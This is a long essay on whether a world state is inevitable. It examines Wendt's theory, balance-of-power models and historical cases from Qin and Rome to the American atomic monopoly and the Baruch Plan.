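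World society begins when states settle all their disputes peacefully and recognition extends to individuals across borders. But no state has promised to help another, and a revolution could bring to power a government that rejects the rules and attacks its neighbours. Wendt imagines three states, A, B and C. A and B live in peace and save the cost of guarding their common border. If C threatens only B, A still has a reason to help, because B's fall would put a hostile army on A's border. States that act on this reasoning are more likely to survive, so mutual defence should spread.

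Once it has spread everywhere, the world has collective security, with recognition for both states and individuals. This is still anarchy, because governments remain sovereign and take part only by consent. Wendt sees regional signs of collective security in the survival of NATO after the Cold War and in the coalition that fought the 1991 Gulf War, though he concedes that the world as a whole is far from this stage.

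### From collective security to a world state

Collective security seems to give everyone most of what they want, and Kant's theory of history stopped at about this point. He doubted that states would surrender their sovereignty and feared that a world state would be despotic. Realists doubt that collective security would work at all, since states tend to find excuses not to fight for someone else. But as Wendt points out, such a failure would lead back to a more warlike anarchy, not to a world state.

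He therefore relies on two other weaknesses. A member could leave the system and rearm, and the others would have no right to stop it. More importantly for Wendt, a sovereign state keeps the right to decide on its own that certain foreigners are enemies and kill them. It may promise never to do so and keep the promise for generations, but the foreigners still depend on its goodwill. He thinks recognition is secure only when someone can enforce it.

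Even if these weaknesses made collective security unstable, the world could still go backwards. Wendt gives three reasons why it would go forwards instead.

Wendt describes two considerations that weaken resistance to a world state, though he accepts that neither gives anyone a reason to want one. The first is the memory of war. The two world wars helped to bring about European integration, and he suggests that a regional nuclear war might one day do the same for the whole world. The second is consistency. If governments already defend one another even when they are in no danger themselves, their only reason for refusing to make that duty binding is to stay free to change their minds. Governments that think of themselves as law-abiding would find that hard to justify.

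That reason has to come from the third, the struggle for recognition. Small states and individuals have little to lose from an authority that protects their status, but great powers have much more, and Wendt calls them arguably the greatest hurdle to a world state. They are fairly safe on their own, can treat other countries more or less as they like, and can ignore demands that would move a weaker government. He cites the United States' reluctance to accept binding multilateral commitments.

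In 2003 Wendt argued that acting alone would become too dangerous for great powers. As destructive weapons spread, weak states and groups, such as North Korea and al-Qaeda, could increasingly threaten strong states. Smaller countries could also federate into new great powers and start arms races with the old ones. Eventually a rational great power would prefer a world that satisfied demands for recognition to one with growing threats.

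However, a threatened great power has other choices. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States invaded two countries and did not submit its use of force to a higher authority. If smaller states federate to balance against a great power, they create another great power, as Waltz would expect under continued anarchy.

In 2015 Wendt still called a world state inevitable, but he had come to think that the last step also needed a moral argument. His argument starts from a world in which all states have become peaceful liberal democracies. Liberals believe that people's basic rights should not depend on where they were born, and democrats believe that power should answer to those it affects. Yet Iraqis had no say in the American decision to invade their country, and thousands of them died. Americans could reply that a people is free to form its own association and exclude outsiders. But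 somebody must first decide who belongs to the people, and no vote can settle that without a prior decision about who may vote. Wendt concludes that liberal democrats designing the world from scratch would never give each of some 190 governments its own right to kill foreigners.

Wendt concedes that nobody could force the United States to join a world state. He expects Americans to join eventually because they could not live with the contradiction between their liberal principles and staying out, and because, like Hegel's master, they want recognition that others give freely. This is a reasonable moral argument but a weak prediction, because people can live with contradictions for a long time. Wendt counts immigration controls as another violation of liberal principles, and liberal democracies have kept those for more than a century with little sign of giving them up. He also has to assume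 that democracy spreads everywhere first, and he does not show that it must.

### The conquest branch

The world could also go directly from the first stage to a single state if one state conquered all the others. The conquered might come to regard the new ruler as legitimate, and the conqueror would then have a world state by Weber's definition.

The outcome then depends on whether the conqueror recognises the conquered peoples as equals. If it refuses, Wendt calls the result an empire and expects them to try to break away sooner or later. If they succeeded, the world would split into separate states again and the process would resume. If the conqueror instead recognises them as full subjects, it has created a stable world state without going through the stages in between. Wendt argues that if Germany, Italy and Japan had conquered the world in the Second World War, either the conquered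 peoples would have revolted and broken up the empire, or the victors would have recognised them and so founded a world state.

In 2015 Wendt thought conquest unlikely, because the United States could not take over the world even as its only superpower, and he doubted that anyone else could. Under his theory, conquest is still possible, but it cannot permanently prevent a world state based on equal recognition.

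Rome partly recognised the peoples it had conquered. In AD 212 the emperor Caracalla gave citizenship to nearly all the free inhabitants of the empire. The western half still collapsed in the fifth century, but Rome is a poor test of what equal recognition could do in a state without foreign enemies, because it had millions of slaves and powerful enemies beyond its borders.

History fits the other half of the argument better, since large empires have seldom held together for long. But almost all of them had rivals who could shelter or arm rebels, and governors so far away that they could plan a revolt before the capital heard of it. A world empire would have no foreign rivals, and modern communications have already removed most of the delay in getting news to the capital. The conqueror might therefore deny its subjects recognition and still prevent them from breaking away. Wendt allows that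 an empire could last for some time, but his conclusion requires that it cannot last indefinitely, and he relies on the cost of repression to support that claim.

### Despotism, nationalism and a world without outsiders

Wendt's first reply to Kant's fear of despotism is that a despotic world state would not be the end of the process, because its subjects would keep struggling for equal recognition. This is true almost by definition, since he makes equal recognition a condition of the final stage. The reply also does little to address what people would suffer under the despotism in the meantime.

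His other replies are more substantial. He points out that India has more than a billion people who speak hundreds of languages, and is still a democracy, if an imperfect one. In 2015 he added that countries would join voluntarily and would insist on checks and balances first, but this reply fails if the world state comes about by conquest. Finally, he argues that anarchy is itself a kind of despotism, because states can kill foreigners without answering to them. That is a fair point about war, but people living under a tyrant today can sometimes flee to another country, and they could not do so under a world state.

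Wendt treats nationalism as evidence for his theory, even though it multiplied the number of states in the twentieth century. In 1945, he says, most people lived in empires that did not recognise them as full subjects. They fought for independence because they wanted recognition, and only after getting it could they freely agree to join something larger. On this view, further break-ups may be necessary before a stable union can form. This is a plausible reading of decolonisation, and former colonies did join the United Nations in large numbers. But Wendt also counts the long fall in the number of states as evidence, and if both a fall and a rise support the theory, neither can support it very much.

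A world state might also lack anyone to define itself against. If every self needs another to recognise it, a state that includes everybody seems to have no one left to do so. Wendt answers that its own members would recognise it, and that it could define itself against the violent anarchy that came before it, much as modern Germany defines itself partly against the Nazi state.

Lee argues in *Freedom, the State, and War* that Hegel would have resisted this conclusion. For Hegel, people become free in practice only within a particular state, whose laws and institutions reconcile their rights with their interests. Such a state must have boundaries and exclude outsiders. The better it reconciles its citizens' rights and interests, the stronger its sense of itself and the more readily it takes offence abroad. So if every state satisfied its own people's desire for recognition, conflicts between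 states could become more intense.

Wendt openly departs from Hegel on this point, so Lee's reading does not refute him. Democracies have also very rarely fought one another, which counts against the idea that contented states are the most quarrelsome. But Lee shows that a theory can start from the same struggle for recognition and end with a world of proud, separate states.

### Shannon's objection

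Wendt helped to found constructivism, and one of his best-known articles argued that anarchy is what states make of it. In *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, Shannon (2005) accuses him of abandoning that insight by claiming that a world state is inevitable. Shannon argues that if people's choices can change the structure of world politics, history may go backwards as well as forwards, and a world state is possible but not inevitable. In Shannon's view, Wendt relies on human agency because his argument needs people to struggle for recognition, but he also neglects it because he allows those struggles only one eventual outcome.

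Wendt had partly anticipated this. In 2003 he wrote that states remain responsible for what they do at every stage and can reach the same end by many routes. They would lose the freedom to make war alone but gain an ability to act together that no state has under anarchy. He advised that if a world state is coming, governments should accept international law now and try to get good terms in the emerging constitution. He also acknowledged the danger that people who believe history has a destination may feel entitled to force others towards it, citing Nazism and Bolshevism.

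In his published reply, *Agency, Teleology and the World State*, Wendt claims three benefits for thinking in terms of an end. It makes people aware of how their everyday actions help or hinder the final outcome, gives them hope that a world state will one day exist, and encourages the belief that humanity can collectively decide its own fate, as individuals decide theirs. According to Lee, who quotes the reply, Wendt also argues that structure need not always limit agency and can help it reach its "fullest expression".

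These are decent reasons to think that people matter on the way to a world state, but they do not answer Shannon's main point, that people might decide against one and keep to that decision. Wendt can say that they will not refuse for ever only if refusal must eventually become unbearable. His 2015 moral argument makes the difficulty worse, because the choice then depends on persuading Americans, who can decline to make it.

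### Where the argument falls short of inevitability

Keeley suggests that, without the comparison to an organism, Wendt's theory amounts to a claim about probabilities. On this reading, a world state based on equal recognition would be more stable than any other arrangement, so if the world keeps changing for long enough, it will probably end up there and stay. Keeley objects that no test can refute this, because a defender can always say that more time is needed. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a step back towards wars of conquest, but Wendt's theory allows any number of such steps.

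Some invented numbers illustrate what the claim requires. Suppose that in each century anarchy has a 5 per cent chance of giving way to a permanent world state. The chance that one has formed is about 40 per cent after ten centuries and 92 per cent after fifty, and it keeps rising towards certainty. If the world state instead has a 5 per cent chance of breaking up in each century, the world will alternate between the two and in the long run spend half its time in each. Now suppose that the world state is permanent, but that anarchy is equally likely to end in some other permanent condition, such as extinction or an unbreakable tyranny. The chance that a world state ever forms is then only 50 per cent.

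A world state is therefore inevitable only if it would last and the world would not get permanently stuck in some other arrangement first. Wendt argues for the first condition at some length but says much less about the second. Keeley thinks the world could well get stuck on the way in a lesser arrangement that it lacks the means to escape. E-International Relations' *The Paradox of Path Dependence* objects to Wendt's theory, among others, on the related ground that political institutions depend heavily on how they developed, so it is unsafe to infer a common destination.

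Consolidation could conceivably stop for good at two blocs. Wendt found this implausible in 2015, when he said that sceptics must believe consolidation will stop at some point, perhaps with two states balancing each other for ever. But two blocs with secure nuclear deterrents could have good reasons to leave each other alone, especially if their citizens already enjoyed equal rights at home. Each bloc's people would lack enforceable recognition from the other, but they might reasonably think this a smaller risk than trusting a common government with all the weapons.

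Wendt identifies a force that could keep pushing states towards a common authority, and he explains better than the argument from weapons why people might come to accept one. But this force pushes hard enough only if refusing recognition becomes steadily more dangerous or burdensome for the strong, which depends on two premises that technology could make false.

The first premise is that destructive weapons spread to the weak. Without such weapons, small states and stateless groups cannot punish great powers that ignore them. Wendt admits in a note that few states have nuclear weapons and that this weakens the argument for now. The second is that holding down unrecognised people stays expensive and risky. Rulers have always needed large numbers of soldiers, police and informers, who want wages and may refuse to fire on a crowd. If the leading state had weapons that others could not copy,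 and machines that did the work of its soldiers and informers, neither premise would hold.

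## Balancing, the realist rebuttal

A state would have to overtake its rivals before it could rule the world with machines and weapons that nobody else could copy, and those rivals might stop it. Realists expect other states to balance against any state that tried to conquer the world. If they are right, the long decline in the number of states should stop while several great powers remain.

### Balance without intention

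Kenneth Waltz gave the best-known account of balancing in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He assumed only that states live under anarchy and want to survive. No government has to want a balance of power, or even understand the idea, for one to form.

Waltz borrowed this reasoning from economics. Shopkeepers who charge far more than their rivals lose customers and must lower their prices or close, so competition keeps prices down even though no shopkeeper is trying to. Similarly, a state that neglects its defences while a neighbour grows stronger may lose its independence. Other governments notice and copy the armies and taxes of successful states. After a few centuries, most of the remaining states are ones that resist a dominant power, whether or not their rulers intend to preserve a balance.

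In balancing theory, power need not be evenly spread at any given moment. In *Toward a Dynamic Theory of International Politics*, Hui (2004) quotes Waltz's prediction that "a balance, once disrupted, will be restored in one way or another" and sets out to explain why this did not happen in ancient China.

The comparison with shops is weak because somebody can open a new shop when one closes, but a conquered state usually leaves its land and taxpayers to the conqueror. The survivors learn of the danger from each conquest, but the state they have to resist also grows stronger. Markets, too, sometimes end in monopoly. Waltz's mechanism preserves a system of several states only if they learn to resist faster than the conqueror grows.

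### Arming and allying

Waltz distinguished two ways of resisting. In internal balancing, a state increases its own strength by raising more troops, improving its economy or copying the leading state's methods. In external balancing, it joins an alliance. A state that arms does not have to trust anyone, but arming takes years and a small country soon reaches its limits. An alliance can add other countries' armies at once, but those countries may not fight. Britain used both methods against Nazi Germany. It began to rearm in the mid-1930s, but it allied with the Soviet Union only after Germany invaded that country in 1941.

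Many alliances have nothing to do with stopping a dominant power, so *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) counts an alliance as balancing only if it aims to check a state that could dominate the whole system. A state that joins the strongest power to get the better of a local rival is doing the opposite, which political scientists call bandwagoning.

### The majority threshold

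Even perfect cooperation among the other states cannot stop a state that is stronger than all of them together. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose built a mathematical theory on this point in *The Balance of Power* (1989). They call an international system stable when no state faces the loss of its sovereignty.

Let r₁, r₂, … rₙ be the power of each state, with r₁ the strongest, and let R be the total. Any group of states with more than R/2 can defeat the rest. A state is essential if at least one winning group would stop winning without it, and the system is stable only if every state is essential. The strongest state can win alone if

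r₁ > r₂ + r₃ + … + rₙ, which is the same as r₁ > R/2.

It then needs nobody's help, so none of the others is essential and it can conquer them all. This is the majority threshold.

Suppose three states hold 45, 30 and 25 per cent of all power. The strongest has a large lead, but the other two together hold 55 per cent and can stop it. Any two can defeat the third, so all three are essential. If the shares are 52, 26 and 22, the two weaker states together hold only 48 per cent and cannot stop the strongest.

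Balancing does not protect every state even below the threshold. Suppose four states have 40, 30, 25 and 5 per cent. Any two of the three larger ones already have a majority, so none of them needs the smallest as an ally. If the strongest absorbs it, the shares become 45, 30 and 25, and consolidation stops there. The theory is therefore compatible with most small states disappearing, as long as a few large ones survive.

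An essential state may still have to give up some of its resources to survive. Suppose the states with 45 and 30 percent of all resources plan to destroy the one with 25 percent and divide what it has. The strongest can gain only 5 of the 25, because with more than 50 it could conquer its partner next, and the partner would not allow that. The threatened state can offer the strongest the same gain without a war by handing over 5 itself. The shares are then 50, 30 and 20, and no state can conquer another. In this model a leading state can reach half of all resources, but the others have strong reason to keep it from getting more.

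The arithmetic assumes that allies can add their power together. Niou and Ordeshook's *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems* treats power as a single divisible resource that states try to maximise and that measures their ability to defeat opponents. Real allies may lose some of their combined strength because they have different weapons, rival generals or armies a thousand miles apart. If the states with 30 and 25 lose a fifth of theirs, their 55 is worth only 44, and the state with 45 can beat them.

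The model also assumes that allies act together and that no state can retaliate ruinously, as one with a second-strike capability could.

A majority may also be temporary if the shares measure the forces states already have rather than all they could raise. If the states with 26 and 22 each enlarge their forces by a tenth and the leader adds none, together they have 52.8 against the leader's 52.

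### Why a stronger coalition may not form

The states with 30 and 25 can defeat the strongest state together, but each would rather the other did the fighting, because both gain if it is stopped and only those who fight lose soldiers and money. If each waits for the other, the strongest state can attack either one alone with a clear advantage. Free riding is most tempting for distant states, because they are less likely to be attacked than the strongest state's neighbours and must pay to move their armies, while neighbours can fight from prepared defences.

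Governments may also recognise the danger too late. Suppose one state has 30 units of power, two others have 35 each, and only the first grows, by 10 per cent a year. It becomes the strongest in the second year, then takes about seven more years to double from 35 to 70 and match the other two combined. At 30 per cent growth, the others would have less than three years to notice, agree and arm. A rapid advance in AI could shorten the time for balancing in the same way.

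The strongest state can bribe a potential opponent to join it. Suppose the state with 45 proposes to the one with 25 that they attack the third and split its 30 equally. The state that accepts grows from 25 to 40, but the strongest now has 60 and no longer needs a partner. A far-sighted government would refuse, but one that fears the third state more, or whose ministers take money from abroad, may accept.

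### Balancing across world history

Most of the evidence for balancing comes from modern Europe. Scholars developed the theory to explain European history, so more European wars cannot show that it holds elsewhere. Kaufman and colleagues instead assembled eight case studies of other systems, including Assyria and its neighbours, the Greek city-states, ancient India, the Americas from 1400 to 1800, and East Asia from 1300 to 1900.

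Kaufman and colleagues tested both the outcome and the behavior that Waltz's theory predicts. If the theory holds everywhere, most systems should have had two or more great powers rather than one dominant state. States should also have armed, allied and copied the strongest state's methods as the danger of domination grew. In the case studies, they report, "the brute outcome over and over again is hegemony, not balance". They then asked whether states had at least tried to resist.

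The book's last chapter also compares how many decades different systems spent under each distribution of power, using data on most of known international history. Overall, balancing occurred about half of the time, according to a reader's notes on the book, *Kaufman, et. al.: The Balance of Power in World History* (2008).

That is far too rare for balancing to be a universal law, but the figure is weaker evidence for a world state than it may seem. Kaufman and colleagues classify a system as hierarchical once one state dominates most of it politically and militarily, even if many others keep their own governments. Korea and Vietnam, for example, acknowledged China's superior rank for centuries while mostly governing themselves. The decades are also not independent observations, since an empire that lasts 300 years counts thirty times.

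Dominance was not always permanent either. Assyria's enemies combined to destroy its capital in 612 BC, but Babylon, one of the victors, then took over much of the Assyrian empire.

Daniel Nexon, who reviews four books on balance-of-power theory in *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?*, concludes that the evidence contradicts the theory's stronger versions. A weaker version might be defensible if it separates the mechanisms Waltz describes from the outcomes he predicts. In that version, anarchy pushes states to resist a dominant power, but they may well fail.

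### Qin's conquest of China

The Chinese states of the seventh to third centuries BC exchanged envoys, marked their borders and formed alliances, much as European states did later. They also balanced against one another for about three hundred years. An alliance led by the state of Qi checked Chu in 656 BC, and Jin stopped Chu again in 632 BC. Later bids for dominance by Wu, Wei and Qi also failed. Yet in 221 BC the western state of Qin completed its conquest of all the others, and its king became the First Emperor.

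Qin had been one of the weaker great powers. Hui attributes its rise largely to reforms that began in 356 BC. The government replaced nobles in the administration with appointed officials whose authority extended to individual households. It gave land to all registered men, taxed almost everything they produced above subsistence and conscripted them into the army. Soldiers could win land and honours, but deserters could face torture and death. Other states had tried similar reforms, but less thoroughly.

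Before 356 BC, Qin started only 11 of 161 wars involving great powers. Between then and 221 BC, it started 51 of 95. Its targets responded with an alliance eight times, and Qin defeated or broke up five of those alliances. Meanwhile, the six other leading states kept attacking one another, which accounted for 27 of the 95 wars. States also struggled to tell which rival was most dangerous. Qi was the leading power until Qin caught up in 288 BC. Four years later, an alliance crushed Qi, removing the state best able to resist Qin.

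Qin was good at making such divisions worse. In 312 BC it offered Chu 600 *li* of territory (a *li* is about half a kilometre) to abandon an alliance with Qi. Chu agreed and received 6. Its furious king attacked Qin twice, lost both campaigns and had to give up 600 *li* of Chu's own land. Some of the best stories about diplomacy in this period come from collections of clever speeches that historians do not fully trust, but the evidence that states fought separately and lost territory is much stronger.

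By 257 BC Qin held about half the territory in the system, and Hui judges that the other six states combined could no longer match it. Even so, in 247 BC an allied army under a single commander from Wei drove Qin back to the Yellow River. Qin then bribed officials at the Wei court to spread a rumour that the commander wanted the throne. The king dismissed him, the alliance fell apart, and no effective one formed again. Qin conquered the six states one at a time between 230 and 221 BC.

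The defeat of 247 BC suggests that crossing the threshold did not make Qin's victory certain, though share of territory is a rough measure of power. By then, however, the other states had little chance of catching up by copying Qin. All of them had attempted reforms earlier, but most had suffered crippling defeats before they recognised the danger. Qin also killed defeated soldiers in large numbers to prevent the other states from rebuilding their armies.

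### Rome and the Mediterranean

At least one ancient ruler, King Hiero of Syracuse, seems to have had the idea of a balance of power. Kaufman and colleagues attribute to Herbert Butterfield and Martin Wight the view that the ancient world had no balance-of-power system because it lacked this idea. But Hiero, an ally of Rome, sent supplies to its enemy Carthage when Carthage's mercenaries revolted in 241 BC. The Greek historian Polybius explains that Hiero wanted Carthage to survive so that the stronger power could not do whatever it liked.

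Few others did as much. After the Carthaginian general Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Cannae in 216 BC, Philip V of Macedon allied with him but never sent an army to Italy. Rome kept Philip busy by allying with his enemies in Greece. Rome could also replace its losses, because it had turned the defeated peoples of Italy into allies who supplied soldiers. Polybius put the number of men available to Rome at over 700,000, while Hannibal had arrived in Italy with fewer than 30,000.

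A worse failure came around 200 BC. Egypt had a child on the throne, and Philip seemed to be planning to divide its possessions with Antiochus III, who ruled much of the Near East. Rhodes and Pergamon, two smaller Greek states, asked Rome for help. Balancing against the threat next door was reasonable, but they did it by inviting in a stronger power from further away. Kaufman and colleagues regard this as a general danger, since a strong but distant state can look less threatening than a weaker neighbour.

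Rome beat Philip V in 197 BC and then, with Philip's help, Antiochus III. When Rome overthrew the Macedonian monarchy in 168 BC, Antiochus IV was invading Egypt. A Roman envoy told him to leave, drew a circle round him in the sand and demanded an answer before he stepped out of it, and Antiochus left. By 30 BC Rome controlled the whole Mediterranean.

### Europe's failed bids

No state has managed the same in modern Europe. In the sixteenth century the Habsburg ruler Charles V held Spain, Austria, the Netherlands and much of Italy. France, which lay between these lands, allied with the Muslim Ottoman Empire against him. A century later Catholic France paid Protestant Sweden to fight the Habsburgs in Germany. England, the Dutch Republic and Austria then joined forces against France under Louis XIV. Coalitions later defeated Napoleon, and Germany in both world wars.

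Waltz's theory fits this outcome, but Hui doubts that balancing alone explains it. The Habsburgs and the early French kings hired mercenaries, borrowed at ruinous rates and sold public offices. These methods raised armies quickly but left rulers with less money and control for the next war. Even when they won, they could seldom hold and exploit their conquests.

Napoleonic France came much closer to dominating Europe, with mass conscription, regular taxes and promotion by merit. But Napoleon depended on allies, who supplied about half of the 600,000 troops he gathered against Russia in 1812. Qin had raised an army of the same size against Chu entirely from its own people, although France probably had more inhabitants than all the Chinese states combined. After his defeat in Russia, Prussia and Austria changed sides, and Britain had the money to support them.

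The political scientist John Vasquez argues that overexpansion, not balancing, defeated Napoleon. Hui replies that anyone who wants to rule everybody must eventually attack neutrals and allies too, so what matters is the order of the attacks. Hitler's defeat fits both views. Britain and France gave way over Czechoslovakia in 1938, and the Soviet Union made a pact with Germany in 1939 and helped it divide Poland. The Soviet Union and the United States entered the war against Germany only in 1941, after Germany invaded the Soviet Union and Japan attacked the United States. The resulting coalition was far stronger than Germany, but it formed largely because the Axis powers had attacked its members.

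Hui rejects the common view that geography protected Europe, pointing out that China also had mountain ranges and great rivers. This is convincing for continental Europe but not for Britain. Neither Napoleon nor Hitler could get an army across the Channel, so Britain, unlike any of Qin's enemies, could lose its allies and still help form the next coalition.

### Land powers and sea powers

Britain itself became far stronger at sea than anyone else, but it provoked much less resistance, and the other great powers did not unite to bring it down. For most of the century after 1805, no navy could seriously challenge it. An 1889 law committed it to a fleet at least equal to the next two largest navies combined, which comes close to a majority threshold at sea.

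In *Balancing on Land and at Sea*, Levy and Thompson (2010) tested whether this was part of a wider pattern. They examined great-power alliances over five centuries and compared responses to the leading land power in Europe with responses to the leading sea power in the world. Coalitions often formed against a dominant power in Europe, but much less often in the global maritime system. When sea power became more concentrated, coalitions against its leader became fewer and smaller, and great powers allied with the leader more often than against it.

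The blog post *Do States Ally Against the Leading Global Power?* (2010) reproduces their explanation. A large army can cross a border, seize land and overthrow a government, whereas a navy mainly protects trade. Sea powers also usually have small armies and little desire to annex other great powers. A dominant sea power may irritate other great powers, but it rarely threatens their existence. It may even be useful to them, because it can offer trade and help against a dangerous neighbour.

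There are exceptions. France, Spain and the Dutch Republic fought Britain during the American War of Independence, partly to weaken it. Germany began building a large battle fleet in 1898 to challenge British naval power, but this helped push Britain towards France and Russia, and the resulting coalition opposed Germany. India's experience was also quite different from that of the great powers, because Britain conquered it.

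So a state may gain an enormous lead without provoking a coalition if the other great powers do not expect it to invade them. This may also help explain why no coalition formed against the United States after 1991. But Britain was not trying to rule France or Germany, so its long primacy is poor evidence that other states would remain passive if a leading power tried to rule them.

### From a region to the whole world

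Qin and Rome ended the independence of most states within their reach, which shows that balancing can fail completely within a region. Neither came near to ruling the world, and Rome never subdued the Parthian Empire to its east. The world is much larger and more varied than any region, and nobody has conquered it yet. But that is limited evidence that balancing works globally, because it is only one case and states on different continents have been in regular contact for only a few centuries.

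Europe's failed bids for dominance also offer limited reassurance. As Kaufman and colleagues note, the historian Ludwig Dehio attributed the survival of Europe's balance to new powers from its edges, above all Russia and the United States. No such power saved Carthage or the Greek kingdoms. If one state came close to dominating the whole world, there would be no outside power that could restore the balance.

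Distance could nevertheless protect the weaker states. The American realist John Mearsheimer argues in *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001) that oceans make global hegemony practically impossible. Ships can carry only part of an army at a time, and troops who land on a defended coast are badly exposed. The Allies succeeded in Normandy in 1944, but they controlled the sea and the air, and most of the German army was fighting in the east. Mearsheimer concludes that a state can at best dominate its own region and try to stop others from dominating theirs. He thinks the United States is the only modern state to have dominated its region, the Americas.

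But water has not always stopped conquerors. Kaufman and colleagues point out that the Aegean hindered Persia's expansion into Greece, while the Romans made the Mediterranean a main route for troops and supplies. The effect of geography depends on technology, which has changed a great deal since 1944. A missile can now cross an ocean in about half an hour, and satellites can watch every coast.

But missiles and satellites cannot occupy a country. In 2003 the United States sent an army halfway round the world and captured Baghdad within three weeks. It then spent years fighting an insurgency in a country of about 25 million people, using as many as 170,000 troops. Modern technology has made it much easier to attack across an ocean, but a conqueror still needs troops on the ground to control the population. Oceans would protect states far less if machines could replace those troops.

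Mearsheimer allows one exception to his argument. A state that could devastate its rivals with nuclear weapons, without fear of retaliation, might dominate the globe, because it could threaten them into submission without landing an army. He considers this unlikely, since rivals would try hard to build nuclear forces that could strike back.

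## The American nuclear monopoly and the unipolar years after 1991

For four years the United States came close to the position Mearsheimer describes. It tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and no other country had one until the Soviet Union's test on 29 August 1949. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the United States again had no equal, this time in almost every kind of power. These are the two closest precedents for the sudden, lopsided lead that some people expect from AI, and neither led to a world state.

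### A small arsenal

At first the United States had very few nuclear bombs. The US Department of Energy counts two in 1945 and 13 in 1947. *Table of US Nuclear Warheads, 1945-2002*, by the American environmental group NRDC, gives higher numbers that rise in much the same way.

| Year | Bombs (Department of Energy) | Bombs (NRDC) | Total explosive power (megatons, Department of Energy) |
|---|---|---|---|
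| 1945 | 2 | 6 | 0.04 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 | 0.18 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 | 0.26 |
| 1948 | 50 | 110 | 1.25 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 | 4.19 |

All the bombs of 1949 together had less explosive power than a single large hydrogen bomb of the 1950s.

Hardly anyone in Washington knew how small the arsenal was. When President Truman found out in 1947, he "looked grim and gray", according to a witness in American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). The armed forces thought they would need about 400 bombs to defeat the Soviet Union, and they did not have that many until 1951.

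Getting the bombs to their targets was also difficult. According to *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the Berlin crisis, only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry atomic bombs between 1946 and mid-1948. These aircraft belonged to one unit in New Mexico and would have had to fly from bases abroad to reach Soviet cities. In 1948 a team of 39 people took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the teams combined could prepare only two a day. When General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command late that year, he ordered a practice attack. Not one crew hit the target, and about half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than three kilometres.

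Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had a much stronger army in Europe. It kept about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising. The United States had the equivalent of two in Germany and could call on ten more from around the world. A policy paper that Truman approved in November 1948 estimated that Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East in about six months. American planners expected to retreat to Britain and Egypt, bomb Soviet industry and then raise a new army to fight their way back.

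### The Harmon Report

In October 1948 the US secretary of defence asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what the planned atomic attack would achieve. Six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force, studied the question under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon. The war plan, Trojan, called for attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. Harmon's committee assumed that every bomb would reach its target and left the likelihood of that to another study.

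Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949), in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, estimated that an American atomic attack could kill 2.7 million people, cause another 4 million casualties and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. They expected that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet government surrender or seriously weaken its control, and that it would make most Soviet citizens more willing to fight. Soviet armies could still advance quickly into Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, though shortages of fuel and equipment would gradually slow them down.

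These conclusions are believable, since the Soviet Union had just fought on against Germany despite losing some 27 million people. The committee's two air force officers also had little reason to understate what bombing could do. Harmon and colleagues still considered the bomb the only way to do serious damage quickly, and recommended that the United States prepare to deliver as many as possible. They thought it would help win a long war, but that troops would still have to fight the rest of it on the ground.

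### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 the United States, Britain and France were turning their occupation zones in Germany into a West German state. Stalin feared that its industry would strengthen a hostile Western bloc. After the Western powers announced a new currency for their zones, Soviet forces stopped road traffic to West Berlin, and on 24 June they cut the railways and waterways. Stalin wanted to force the Western powers to negotiate over Germany or abandon their part of the city.

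The American monopoly did not prevent this challenge, but it probably limited how far Stalin took it. The Soviet army made no preparations for a wider war. Soviet officers kept working with Western officers at the centre that managed the air routes, and the Soviets did not jam the radars the airlift depended on. They also let some food and coal into West Berlin from the surrounding Soviet zone. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949, having failed to stop the creation of West Germany.

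*The Soviet Union versus the United States* contains little direct evidence that Soviet leaders discussed the bomb when they made decisions about Berlin, so the bomb's role is mostly an inference from their caution. Stalin had other reasons to avoid a war so soon after the Second World War. But he privately called the bomb a "powerful thing", and he had already backed down over Iran, Turkey and a Soviet occupation zone in Japan.

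The monopoly seems to have helped the United States hold what it already had, but it was much less useful for making the Soviet Union give up anything important. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe. Stalin could more easily believe that the Americans would use the bomb to defend their troops than to take away his country's independence.

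### The Baruch Plan

The United States also offered to give up its monopoly. In March 1946 a group of American officials and scientists proposed an international Atomic Development Authority, which would have been something like a world government with a single task. It would have controlled the world's uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. Any government that opened its own uranium mine would have been breaking the rules, whatever it said the uranium was for.

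Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations that June. Baruch added that the authority must be able to punish violators and that no great power should be able to veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed that governments ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks before agreeing on a system of inspection. In late December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviet Union.

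Each side had good reasons to reject the other's plan. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit foreign inspectors and stop its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs. It would also have lost its veto, and would have been outvoted because most of the other governments involved were friendly to the United States. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have given up its main means of countering the Red Army in return for a promise it could not check.

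A more generous American offer might have failed too. Stalin ordered a crash programme as soon as the war ended, telling his scientists that the bomb would "remove the great danger from us". He had little reason to accept a permanent ban when he could expect his own bomb in a few years.

### Russell's case for an ultimatum

The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the West should use the American monopoly before it ended. In the late 1940s he argued that the countries in favour of international control should form an alliance and threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it joined and let in inspectors. The alliance could then grow into a world government with a monopoly of all major weapons. Russell hoped the threat would be enough, but he was willing to accept a war.

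He reasoned that the quarrel would otherwise continue until the Soviet Union had a large stock of atomic bombs, and would then end in an atomic war. He thought a war fought while only one side had the bomb would be less destructive. In a private letter of 1948 he admitted that the Red Army would probably overrun Western Europe first, but he still thought victory would be worth it.

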